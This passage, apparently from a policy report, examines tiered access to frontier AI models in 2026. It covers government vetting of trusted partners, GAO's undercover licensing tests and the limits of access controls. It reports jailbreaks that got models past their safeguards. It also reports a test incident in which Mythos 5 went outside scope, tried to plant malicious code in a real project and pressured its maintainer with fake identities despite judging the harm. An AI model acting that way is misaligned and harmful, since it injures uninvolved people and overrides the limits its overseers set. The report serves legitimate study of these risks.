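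The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, that someone had used to make Fable find a few minor, already known software flaws. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned that the models could be jailbroken for malicious purposes.

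On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" again. Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted that it was unclear which organizations these were. The same day, OpenAI limited its new general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them, but *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story on AsiaOne, put their number at roughly 20.

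Both restrictions were brief. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic announced that Fable would return worldwide the next day, DW reported. By August OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol to the public too.

### Who approves the partners

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the June order called for. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) says that three government departments run it with industry volunteers to find software flaws with AI, confirm them and coordinate repairs.

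Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who described an arrangement much closer to government control. One source said Gold Eagle would have the White House decide which companies could use new models. CNBC also reported that future releases through programs like Glasswing and Daybreak would require the government to explicitly approve the partners. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve companies' releases, that all testing and meetings are voluntary, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

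The order's text partly supports the official. The passage that Gold Eagle is based on concerns vulnerabilities and doesn't mention choosing customers. Joint selection of partners is part of the separate framework, which is voluntary for developers.

But the official's description doesn't fit what happened in June. In a letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), Lutnick wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" to let the partners use Mythos 5. That was an approval, and Anthropic could not legally have gone ahead without it. OpenAI did have a formal choice about Sol, but it had just watched a competitor lose its two best models overnight, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a request. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the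 framework as relying on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

The administration finished the framework at the start of August, an official confirmed to CBS News without giving details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others discussed it at the White House and agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it requires secure storage for the models under review and detailed logs of who uses them. Several officials take part in each review, rather than a single office. Companies that weren't invited to the meeting did not know what the framework contained.

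On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published the framework. By then, companies badly wanted to become trusted partners, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

No official text of the framework or list of partners appears to have become public by early December. The clearest sign that the government still has a role is that it helps review applicants for Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's cyber program. This confirms the July reports, but only for one tier at one company. It is still unknown whether every partner list needs approval.

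### Criteria, records and appeals

An authorization decision needs a rule, somebody to apply it, a record of the result and a way to correct mistakes. Much of this is not publicly visible for the government's decisions.

| | Directive of June 12 | First customers for GPT-5.6 Sol | Trusted partners under the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Commerce Department | The administration | Developers and officials together |
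| **On what criteria** | Nationality | Not public | Not public |
| **Who keeps the record** | Anthropic, had it tried to sort its users | Not public | Not public, apart from the logs of government reviews |
| **How to appeal** | Negotiation with the government | No public procedure | No public procedure |

Suppose the hospital applies to become a trusted partner and is refused. The June order seems to support its application, since it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. But the order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Other laws might still help the hospital, but it would first have to find out who refused it. The developer could say the government made the decision, while the White House's position is that companies decide.

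Anthropic got a decision reversed after more than two weeks of what Semafor describes as intense, daily talks with a member of the president's cabinet. A hospital has no such way to get a decision reversed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote an AI bill, complained in the Associated Press story that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

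Approval can also be temporary. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Lutnick kept the power to change the list of Mythos partners at any time and to reimpose licensing. An auditor would need dated copies of the list, as with Daybreak's changing rules.

### Why nobody can audit an unpublished rule

An auditor needs to know the intended policy to look for errors in access control. Suppose officials approve 20 of 50 applicants for a new model. An auditor with the list can check that those 20 organizations, and no others, have access. This tests whether the developer enforced the decision, but not whether officials followed their own criteria.

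If officials accepted one regional hospital and refused a very similar one, the reason might be a clerical error, favoritism or sound secret intelligence. An outsider who hasn't seen the criteria can't tell which. The developer can prove that it followed the list, but if it helped choose the partners, it can't show the public that it chose them properly.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the process for measuring a model's cyber skills and the threshold for coverage. Publishing these could show adversaries what the NSA can measure, and a developer might train a model to score just below the threshold. An inspector with a security clearance could still audit the decisions against the classified rule.

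The case for hiding the eligibility criteria is weaker. Axios points out that the order does not classify the framework, which is also supposed to specify the trusted partners. Impostors can learn from published criteria what to fake, but Anthropic and OpenAI accept that risk and publish many of theirs. Secrecy also favors companies that are already involved. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, and that groups on both the left and the right want the White House to publish the framework.

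### What a nationality rule demands

The June directive had a clear criterion, nationality, but Anthropic's service wasn't built to apply it. When a business signs up, a developer checks the business but doesn't check the nationality of its employees. An API key identifies a project, so it doesn't show the nationality of the people using it.

Suppose the hospital is in Ohio and its analyst is a Canadian citizen. The analyst's request comes from an American organization and an American network address, with a genuine login and the correct entitlement. It still breaks the rule, and only the hospital's personnel office has the information that would show this. Even that office might not have known whether the rule covered an analyst who was a permanent resident or had two nationalities, because Anthropic's statement doesn't make clear how the directive treated such people.

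Greenberg Traurig points out that the problem extends beyond people who log in. A company may have built Claude into a sales tool, a programming tool or an automated agent, and a foreign employee's use of it in an American office can count as a "deemed export", even though nothing has left the country. The company would have to find every system that could reach the restricted models, including any that switch to the newest model automatically, and work out who uses each one. Complete mediation for nationality therefore requires checks inside customers' own software, which the model's developer can't add.

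The directive covered "any foreign national" and took effect at once, so Anthropic's only safe way to obey was to switch Fable off. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and asking every user for a passport would not have solved the problem quickly. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 50 million foreign nationals used a service and a new check correctly identified 99.9% of them, 50,000 would still have access that the directive forbids.

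Lutnick's list of partners was much easier to enforce because software can match an organization's name. A developer that expects another nationality rule could prepare by having its business customers record who may use a restricted model and attest to their status. The developer would then depend on those customers' records, as OpenAI already does for much of Daybreak.

### Security reasons and objections

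The government had grounds for concern. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking capabilities. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic's chief executive of getting everyone "really worried", but conceded that there was "some truth to it". If a jailbreak had unlocked most of Fable's restricted capabilities, attackers could have collected working exploits while officials and Anthropic argued over the evidence. The government may also have had information it could not share. Companies that choose their own partners also have commercial reasons to favor large customers, which is an argument for giving someone else a say.

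Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. OpenAI complied with the request about Sol but said that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

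Both companies were defending their own products, but independent specialists raised similar objections. Alex Stamos of Stanford University, who also works for an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of the Fable research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He said it showed no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an earlier version of the Associated Press story. He also claimed that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the ban. That may be too strong, since Amazon was among the companies that had raised the alarm. But more than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing in a letter that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to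 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

The critics seem right about the directive's design. A jailbreak works the same way whoever types it, so a rule based on nationality would have stopped a hospital in France but not a criminal in Texas. The directive dealt with the stated danger only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so shut everyone out.

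The partial restoration of June 26 is easier to defend. The government allowed Mythos while Fable stayed off. If officials doubted that Fable's safeguards could withstand a jailbreak, Mythos was the safer of the two despite its looser safeguards, because access was limited to vetted defenders.

Government control also applies only to some models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out models with open weights. On the day CNBC published its report, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks called the result "concerning" and warned that other countries wouldn't follow American rules. If open models stay this close, a long wait for approval hurts defenders more than attackers, who don't apply.

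### Defenders in allied countries

The list of partners that received Mythos 5 in June included only US organizations. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Axios asked the European Union, which declined to comment, and Britain, which did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appears to have agreed. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 and at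 first offered the model only to US organizations. It said it was working with the government to add international partners as quickly as possible.

A government understandably wants to secure its own systems first, and a delay of up to 30 days may do allies little harm. But British and American hospitals often run the same software. Since a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, patching American systems can leave a British hospital more exposed until it installs the patch too.

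The delay may also harm Americans. The British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, along with the US government and private firms. If the institute receives models only after the American review, it will have less time to find weaknesses before release, so a jailbreak it would have caught could reach users in both countries.

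## Undercover tests of licensing and what they show about vetting

Restricting a model to approved users requires someone to read applications and decide whether each applicant is genuine. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how often its reviewers get this wrong, though Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier description of its Cyber Verification Program that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". The best public evidence on the opposite mistake, approving someone who should have been refused, comes from another field. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for the US Congress, has run three tests since 2007 in which undercover investigators tried to buy radioactive material.

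### Five applications and two licenses

Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, and industrial firms use it to find flaws in welds. Terrorists could use it in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives. A buyer needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that issues licenses in its place. An international scale sorts quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. Category 3 begins at the amount that can permanently injure a person, and category 2 begins at ten times that amount.

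*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes the first test. GAO created two fake companies and applied for licenses, one from the NRC and one from a state. The NRC granted a license in about four weeks. Its guidance listed 12 screening criteria, such as whether the applicant appeared to be a legitimate business, but examiners could skip the suggested checks if they saw no reason for suspicion. The state's examiner said she would visit the company's office before deciding. The company had no office, so the investigators withdrew the application.

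The NRC suspended licensing on June 1, 2007, and issued stricter guidance 11 days later, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security*. In July the agency promised that every new applicant for these materials would be visited or have to appear in person (NRC, 2007). The following year it told reviewers to stop presuming that unknown applicants were honest and to visit all of them.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports a test of these new rules with three more fake companies. GAO designed the companies to fail vetting, renting empty premises and doing nothing to make them look like working businesses. Two regulators rejected the applications. The third accepted the investigators' promises about what they would build and whom they would hire, and an official handed over the license at the end of the visit.

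| | 2007 | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applications for a license** | 2 | 3 | None |
| **Licenses granted** | 1 | 1 | None sought |
| **Sellers who accepted an altered or forged license** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Largest quantity within reach** | Category 3 | Category 2 | Category 3 from each seller |
| **Regulator's main response** | Visits or meetings for new applicants | Retraining, then stricter rules for visits | Reminders to sellers, and a draft rule that failed |

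GAO succeeded once in two attempts and once in three, which is too few attempts to show whether vetting improved. A standard 95% confidence interval for one success in three runs from about 1% to 91%. GAO also did not choose the states at random, and one had a history of weaknesses in its program. An attacker who had put some effort into the premises might have done better than GAO.

### What the careful reviewers did

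The individual cases are more informative than the totals. One regulator in the 2016 test asked detailed questions about the company's past, requested business documents the company couldn't produce, and tried and failed to confirm its safety officer's work history. Another refused to issue a license until it could see safe storage and other equipment in place. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, explains that these two regulators had followed every step of the procedure, but the one that granted the license had not.

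This suggests that the procedure was sound and that one office applied it carelessly. An auditor who had read only the forms and the ratings could easily have suspected the wrong office. The regulator that approved the fake company used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two, and the NRC had rated it satisfactory in every area at its latest review. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under heightened oversight because of problems with its licensing staff.

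The NRC and the states had retrained all their licensing and inspection staff by December 2015. In 2019 the NRC updated its guidance to require regulators to visit every unknown applicant in person and ask about security. GAO considers its recommendation on this point implemented, but it does not appear to have tested the licensing step undercover since then, so there is no public evidence of how well the retraining worked.

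### Licenses that sellers didn't check

In the first two tests, the investigators went on to place orders with suppliers. In 2007 they altered their genuine license so that it seemed to allow much larger purchases, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them. In 2016 one supplier accepted the genuine license and another accepted an altered version. Each 2016 order was for a category 3 quantity, but together they added up to category 2, which would normally have triggered stricter controls.

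The 2022 test bypassed the reviewers. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators sent a forged license to two American vendors, and both shipped a category 3 quantity of radioactive material. The investigators refused delivery, so the material never left the control of the vendors and shippers. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that a third order failed because somebody identified the license as fraudulent. This seems to be a case in GAO's report in which a foreign vendor asked the state named on the license whether it was real, and the state contacted the FBI. US rules did not require the vendor to ask, and asking was against its financial interest.

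Vendors must confirm a license for category 1 or 2 with the regulator or through its online system, but for category 3 they may rely on a copy of the license. The two American vendors may therefore not have broken any rules.

GAO recommended in 2016 and 2022 that the NRC require vendors to check category 3 licenses with the regulator. NRC staff drafted such a rule, but the commissioners split 2–2 on it in March 2024, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024). Two years later GAO recorded no further action on the rule, and the NRC had postponed work on making licenses harder to forge. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (June 2026) still listed the problem among those needing the chairman's attention. The regulator improved its vetting after each failure, but 19 years after the first test it had not fixed the weakness in how sellers check licenses.

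The two agencies disagree about whether the fix is worth its cost. The NRC counts prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which a category 3 quantity is unlikely to cause. GAO also counts evacuation, cleanup and lost business, which studies put at $24 billion to $30 billion for a single incident. GAO compares this with about $27 million over ten years for the costliest plan the NRC considered for tracking category 3 materials and licenses. The plan would pay for itself if it lowered the ten-year chance of one such incident by about 0.1 percentage points. The NRC fairly objects that GAO's reasoning leaves out how likely an attack is, but the NRC did not quantify the benefits of tracking in its own analysis.

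### Who applicants are and what they want

GAO had incorporated its two companies in 2007, so a check of the state's register would have found them, but neither had an actual business. The reviewers who caught the fakes in 2016 did so by asking about the work, the premises and the staff, which is closer to judging purpose than to proving identity.

Remote applicants' identities are becoming harder to verify. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned banks about criminals who altered identity documents or generated them with AI to get past checks on new customers. Banks had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023, and some of the criminals had managed to open accounts. The warning doesn't establish how often this fraud succeeds against banks, or how well the document checks used by OpenAI and Anthropic would resist it.

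Even a perfect identity check would not reveal an applicant's purpose. A genuine penetration tester with a valid passport may plan to rob a client. Anthropic judges identity and purpose separately, so it may turn away an organization whose identity it has confirmed.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence of a working business. A small testing firm without a recognized industry credential must have been registered for at least a year, have at least two certified testers, and supply a recent test report, statement of work or client reference. A company's internal team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements resemble the questions that exposed GAO's fake companies, because an impostor would have to invent records that a genuine firm already has. However, they are better evidence of an applicant's past work than of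 its future conduct.

In the 2022 test, the vendor that checked with the issuer discovered the forgery, while the two that trusted a copy did not. Anthropic's preference for evidence it can check independently applies the same lesson.

### Ten attackers among 20,000 applicants

Reviewers have to find a few attackers among many honest applicants. In an invented example, 20,000 people apply to a program and ten are malicious. Reviewers reject 90% of the malicious applicants and 2% of the honest ones.

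| | Malicious | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applied** | 10 | 19,990 | 20,000 |
| **Refused** | 9 | About 400 | About 409 |
| **Admitted** | 1 | About 19,590 | About 19,591 |

The program admits one attacker and refuses about 400 genuine applicants. About 98% of its refusals are mistakes, even though the vetting is correct in about 98% of cases. If the developer tightens the criteria to catch that attacker, it will probably refuse hundreds more genuine applicants.

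The 90% may also be too high. Two of GAO's five applications for a license succeeded. If reviewers of applications for AI access did no better, four of the ten attackers would gain access on their first attempt.

The rarity of attackers also affects reviewers. A reviewer who handles 20 applications a day would meet an attacker about once in 100 working days, and would usually never learn which applicant it was. Such a reviewer might come to accept assurances, as the third regulator did in 2016.

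The result changes when refused applicants try again. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success as the first, then after *k* attempts the expected number of attackers admitted is 10 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>), and the expected number of genuine applicants still refused is 19,990 × 0.02<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Attempts allowed | Attackers admitted | Genuine applicants still refused |
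|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0 | 400 |
| **2** | 1.9 | 8 |
| **5** | 4.1 | Almost none |
| **10** | 6.5 | Almost none |

A second attempt corrects nearly all the mistaken refusals but admits about one more attacker. Further attempts help almost nobody except attackers. A developer therefore has good reason to let people reapply, as Anthropic does after seven days, and to look more closely at anyone who keeps reapplying.

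Real attempts, however, are not independent. A small foreign laboratory that a reviewer refused because it appears in no register will probably fail again for the same reason, so the table overstates how much reapplying helps genuine applicants. Attackers may do better than the table shows if they learn from each refusal what to change, or worse if the developer recognizes them and the next reviewer can see why the last one refused.

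### How far the comparison goes

AI access programs resemble the licensing of radioactive materials in several ways. Attackers are rare, and experienced reviewers are scarce. Anthropic says that high demand is slowing its reviews for Red Team Access. Small permissions can also add up. GAO's two purchases in 2016 were each below the threshold for stricter controls. Similarly, two AI companies that each approve the same person for a modest tier may have no way to notice the person's combined access.

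The forged license has a less direct parallel in AI access. The NRC issues a document that the buyer shows to a seller, whereas an AI developer usually checks its own records to see what a customer is authorized to use, so the customer has no document to alter. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud company have to link their cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal, which ties the approval to a particular account. The parallel is closer at the application stage, where the applicant supplies certificates and test reports.

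An AI developer can also do far more after approval than the NRC can. The NRC inspects new licensees within 12 months, while a developer can screen every request from the first day and close an account within minutes. When the NRC learned of the fake company in 2015, it had to ensure the state revoked the license, then warn manufacturers, distributors and 36 other states. A vetting mistake should therefore do less harm at an AI developer, provided the developer can use monitoring to distinguish the impostor's requests from a real tester's.

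Radioactive material is easier to control than model output in one way, because it has to be shipped. A suspicious vendor has days to make a phone call before shipping, and GAO's investigators could send the boxes back. A model delivers a working exploit in the same session in which the user asks for it.

A developer with thousands of applicants around the world also can't make site visits to all of them, although it could visit or interview the few organizations that apply for its highest tier. An AI developer acts as both regulator and vendor because it earns money from the customers it approves, whereas the NRC does not sell the material it licenses.

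## What assurance tiered access can give

Tiered access is supposed to keep a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it. The table compares nine cases in which this kind of control failed or could have failed. In the last case, from July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the model.

| Case | What failed or was at risk | Who noticed | How long it lasted | Could access be revoked? | Known harm |
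|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | A vendor's access | A reporter | At least two weeks | Reportedly, once Anthropic knew | None |
| **Storm-2139** | Customers' keys | Microsoft | Several months | Yes, but the group had other keys | Thousands of abusive images, Microsoft alleges |
| **xAI keys** | Keys that staff published | A security company | At least 59 days after the first warning | Yes, but only by xAI | None |
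| **Fraudulent Claude accounts** | Checks at sign-up | Anthropic | Weeks to months | Yes, but new accounts replaced them | Rivals trained on the answers, Anthropic alleges |
| **Daybreak Blue** | Identity verification | OpenAI | Not public | Yes | None |
| **Storm-0558** | An old signing key and a missing check | A customer | At least six weeks | Yes, within eight days of the report | Stolen government email |
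| **Entra ID flaw** | A check on which organization a token came from | An outside researcher | Not public | Microsoft closed the flaw in three days | None, though logs were incomplete |
| **Fake radioactive materials company, 2016** | One regulator's review | GAO, which ran the test | Until GAO revealed it | Yes | None |
| **AISI's test of Mythos 5** | The model's own conduct | AISI | About three days | Yes, within an hour | None |

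In five of the nine cases, someone outside the organization that ran the control noticed the failure first. The true share is probably lower, since a company that finds and fixes its own mistake often has no reason to publish it. But discovery was usually the slow part, and once the right people knew, they often ended the access within hours or days. Revocation fell short mainly against Storm-2139 and the groups behind the fraudulent accounts, who could replace whatever they lost.

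Most of the failures came through something already trusted, such as a vendor, a customer's key or an old component. The exceptions are the fraudulent accounts, Daybreak Blue and the fake company, where the weak point was the check on newcomers.

The cases differ most in the harm they did. The three with known or alleged victims all involved organized groups seeking money, training data or intelligence. In the others, hobbyists, researchers or official testers got in, or nobody is known to have done so. The controls shouldn't be credited for this difference. The xAI keys were no safer than the Azure keys, and the outcomes may have differed only because of who found them.

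### The argument in five premises

The case for a restricted tier, put as strongly as possible, depends on five premises:

1. Every request for the restricted capability passes through the developer's gate.
2. Each decision at the gate follows the developer's rule.
3. Whoever uses a credential is the person or organization the developer vetted.
4. A vetted user will not cause serious harm.
5. People without approval can't get an equal capability elsewhere.

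If all five premises are true, nobody will do serious harm with the capability. The first four cover only the developer's own service. Without the fifth, an attacker could do the same damage with somebody else's model. Monitoring and revocation are not on the list because they limit the damage after a premise has failed.

No large service is likely to satisfy the first four without exception, so what matters is how often each fails and how badly.

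The first premise failed when people reached OpenAI's o1 by altering a web address, and it may have failed for Mythos Preview. A developer can check only the routes it knows about, and it may not know about all of them. Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for cybersecurity tests in which its models had mistakenly had access to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test records that found three incidents in which Claude had got into real systems. The scan missed a set of records it should have included, and one of them contained a fourth incident, which happened in January and which Anthropic found in August. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious. These routes ran from a model to the internet rather than from a user to a model, but in both cases someone has to list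 what to check, and Anthropic's list was incomplete even though the company had strong reasons to get it right.

The second premise is the easiest to improve, because a developer can compare its records with its rule and correct the differences, as OpenAI did when it removed the Daybreak Blue accounts. But customers' administrators also make many of the decisions, and the research on excess permissions suggests that they often grant too much access. Outsiders can't test the premise when the rule is secret, as it is for the US government's choice of trusted partners.

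Criminals trade ordinary AI accounts, so the third premise fails routinely on public tiers. It should fail less often in vetted programs, which require stronger logins and shorter-lived keys. There is no public report of an account stolen from one of these programs. The premise is most likely to hold for an individual who logs in with a registered security key, and least likely for a vendor whose staff share a login.

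### A trusted tester and an unreliable model

The fourth premise is about people, and developers support it by vetting them. AISI would pass any sensible vetting. It is a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and developers let it switch off their cyber safeguards for these tests.

In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking challenge, to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and deliberately left them connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The behavior began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual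 traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

Vetting users does not check how the model itself behaves. No access control failed in this case: the tester was genuine, its purpose was legitimate, nobody had stolen a credential, and Anthropic had agreed to the looser settings.

AISI's setup explains part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI also had not thought it necessary to tell the model to leave outsiders alone, so the instructions didn't say to. But the model also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) were affected.

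One possible explanation is that the model mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, since it had described its targets as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the episode in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the model's notes on its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

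So the model could usually give the right answer about the maintainer without acting on it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model convinces itself that its approach is acceptable. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. All the reasoning errors the researchers classed as clearly invalid favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

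Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked after stating that doing so would hurt real people. The size of this gap depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Claude Opus 5.5, the newest of the seven, did not attack. That is encouraging, but the researchers think it may partly be because Opus 5.5 more often suspected a test, which would make its good behavior weaker evidence of how it would behave in real work.

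Applying the 21% to customers of a trusted access program would be wrong, because AISI had turned the cyber safeguards off, while most approved customers still have safeguards, though looser ones. AISI also found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. However, those customers do run agents against real systems, and customers in the upper tiers get access for that purpose. AISI warns that agents in a "privileged-access setting" could cause harm by going beyond what they were authorized to do.

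Suppose the hospital's analyst has the right tier and asks an agent to test the patient records server. The agent gets stuck, finds that it can reach the neighboring clinic's network, and tries there instead. The analyst has done nothing dishonest, so better vetting would not have prevented this, but a network that gave the agent no path to the clinic would have. AISI (2026) similarly concludes that its own test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. OpenAI gives Daybreak customers similar advice.

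The fourth premise must therefore cover both the vetted user and any model that works for them. Much less evidence supports this broader premise, because vetting mostly concerns the applicant.

### How long a capability stays scarce

An attacker who can download an equally good model has no reason to apply for a restricted one, and nobody can withdraw weights once they are public. How long the fifth premise remains true depends on how quickly open models catch up.

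Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that reached the best open model's score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method to cybersecurity in July 2026. On short tasks that test a single skill, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks with many steps, it matched one released almost seven months earlier.

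In October the research group Epoch AI repeated the comparison with a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it matched the level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, had scored 162 and 165. The best closed models had since reached 171.

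The lag is shorter for general capability. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Some of these figures include time that passed after the open model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the other 29 days passed after that. Barry's six to seven months for GLM-5.3 also run to the date of the comparison. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, the nearest closed models were only four or five months old, so Barry's figure is not evidence that the gap has widened since AISI measured it at four to seven months in July.

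| | Field | Lag when the open model came out | Lag at a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2** | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | |
| **GLM-5.3** | Cybersecurity | About 4 to 5 months | 6 to 7 months (October) |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | General | 64 days | 93 days (December 3) |
| **Amazon Ergo** | General | 175 days | 177 days (December 3) |

For tiered access, the lag at release matters more, because attackers have the open model from that day on. This lag has been shrinking in cybersecurity. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

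The general figures may understate approved users' head start, because Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use. The measured gap begins when one of those models reaches a given score, even if a restricted model such as Mythos Preview reached it months earlier.

### What the delay bought

Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far of a restricted capability becoming widely available. Anthropic announced it in April, and GLM-5.3 followed about four months later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that the restricted release gave defenders a head start on malicious users with similarly capable models, but that "those models have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

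Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but others have also found the model strong, if not quite equal to the restricted Mythos Preview. It scored five points lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, where some scores rest on only a few tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. That is a low success rate, but an attacker may need only the attacks that work. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on a widely used program with about $1,000 of computing, starting from security fixes that the program's maker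 had published but not yet delivered to users.

During the four months, Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But a vulnerability remains dangerous until someone repairs it, and repairs were slow at first. If repairs lag far behind discoveries, a developer may gain little by doubling the number of approved defenders.

Whether the hospital can repair its flaws in time depends on how soon open models catch up. Suppose approval takes two weeks, and finding and repairing the flaws takes another 90 days, a figure invented for illustration. The hospital would then finish after 104 days, which is 76 days early if open models catch up after 180 days but two weeks late if they catch up after 90.

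Tiered access therefore gives only temporary protection, and how long it lasts has to be estimated separately for each field. The lag has been longer in cybersecurity than in general capability, at least for the leading Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated that the general lag averaged four months in the first part of 2026. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Barry's cybersecurity comparison, so that comparison may already be out of date.

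None of these measurements covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. A four-month delay would also protect people less in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to everyone, but developing a vaccine takes much longer, and nobody can prepare one for every virus that someone might design. A developer might reasonably want to restrict a biological capability for years, but a long restriction gives credentials more time to leak and rivals more time to publish a similar model.

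### Five claims, from best to least supported

A developer might make any of the following claims for a restricted tier. The evidence for them becomes weaker down the list.

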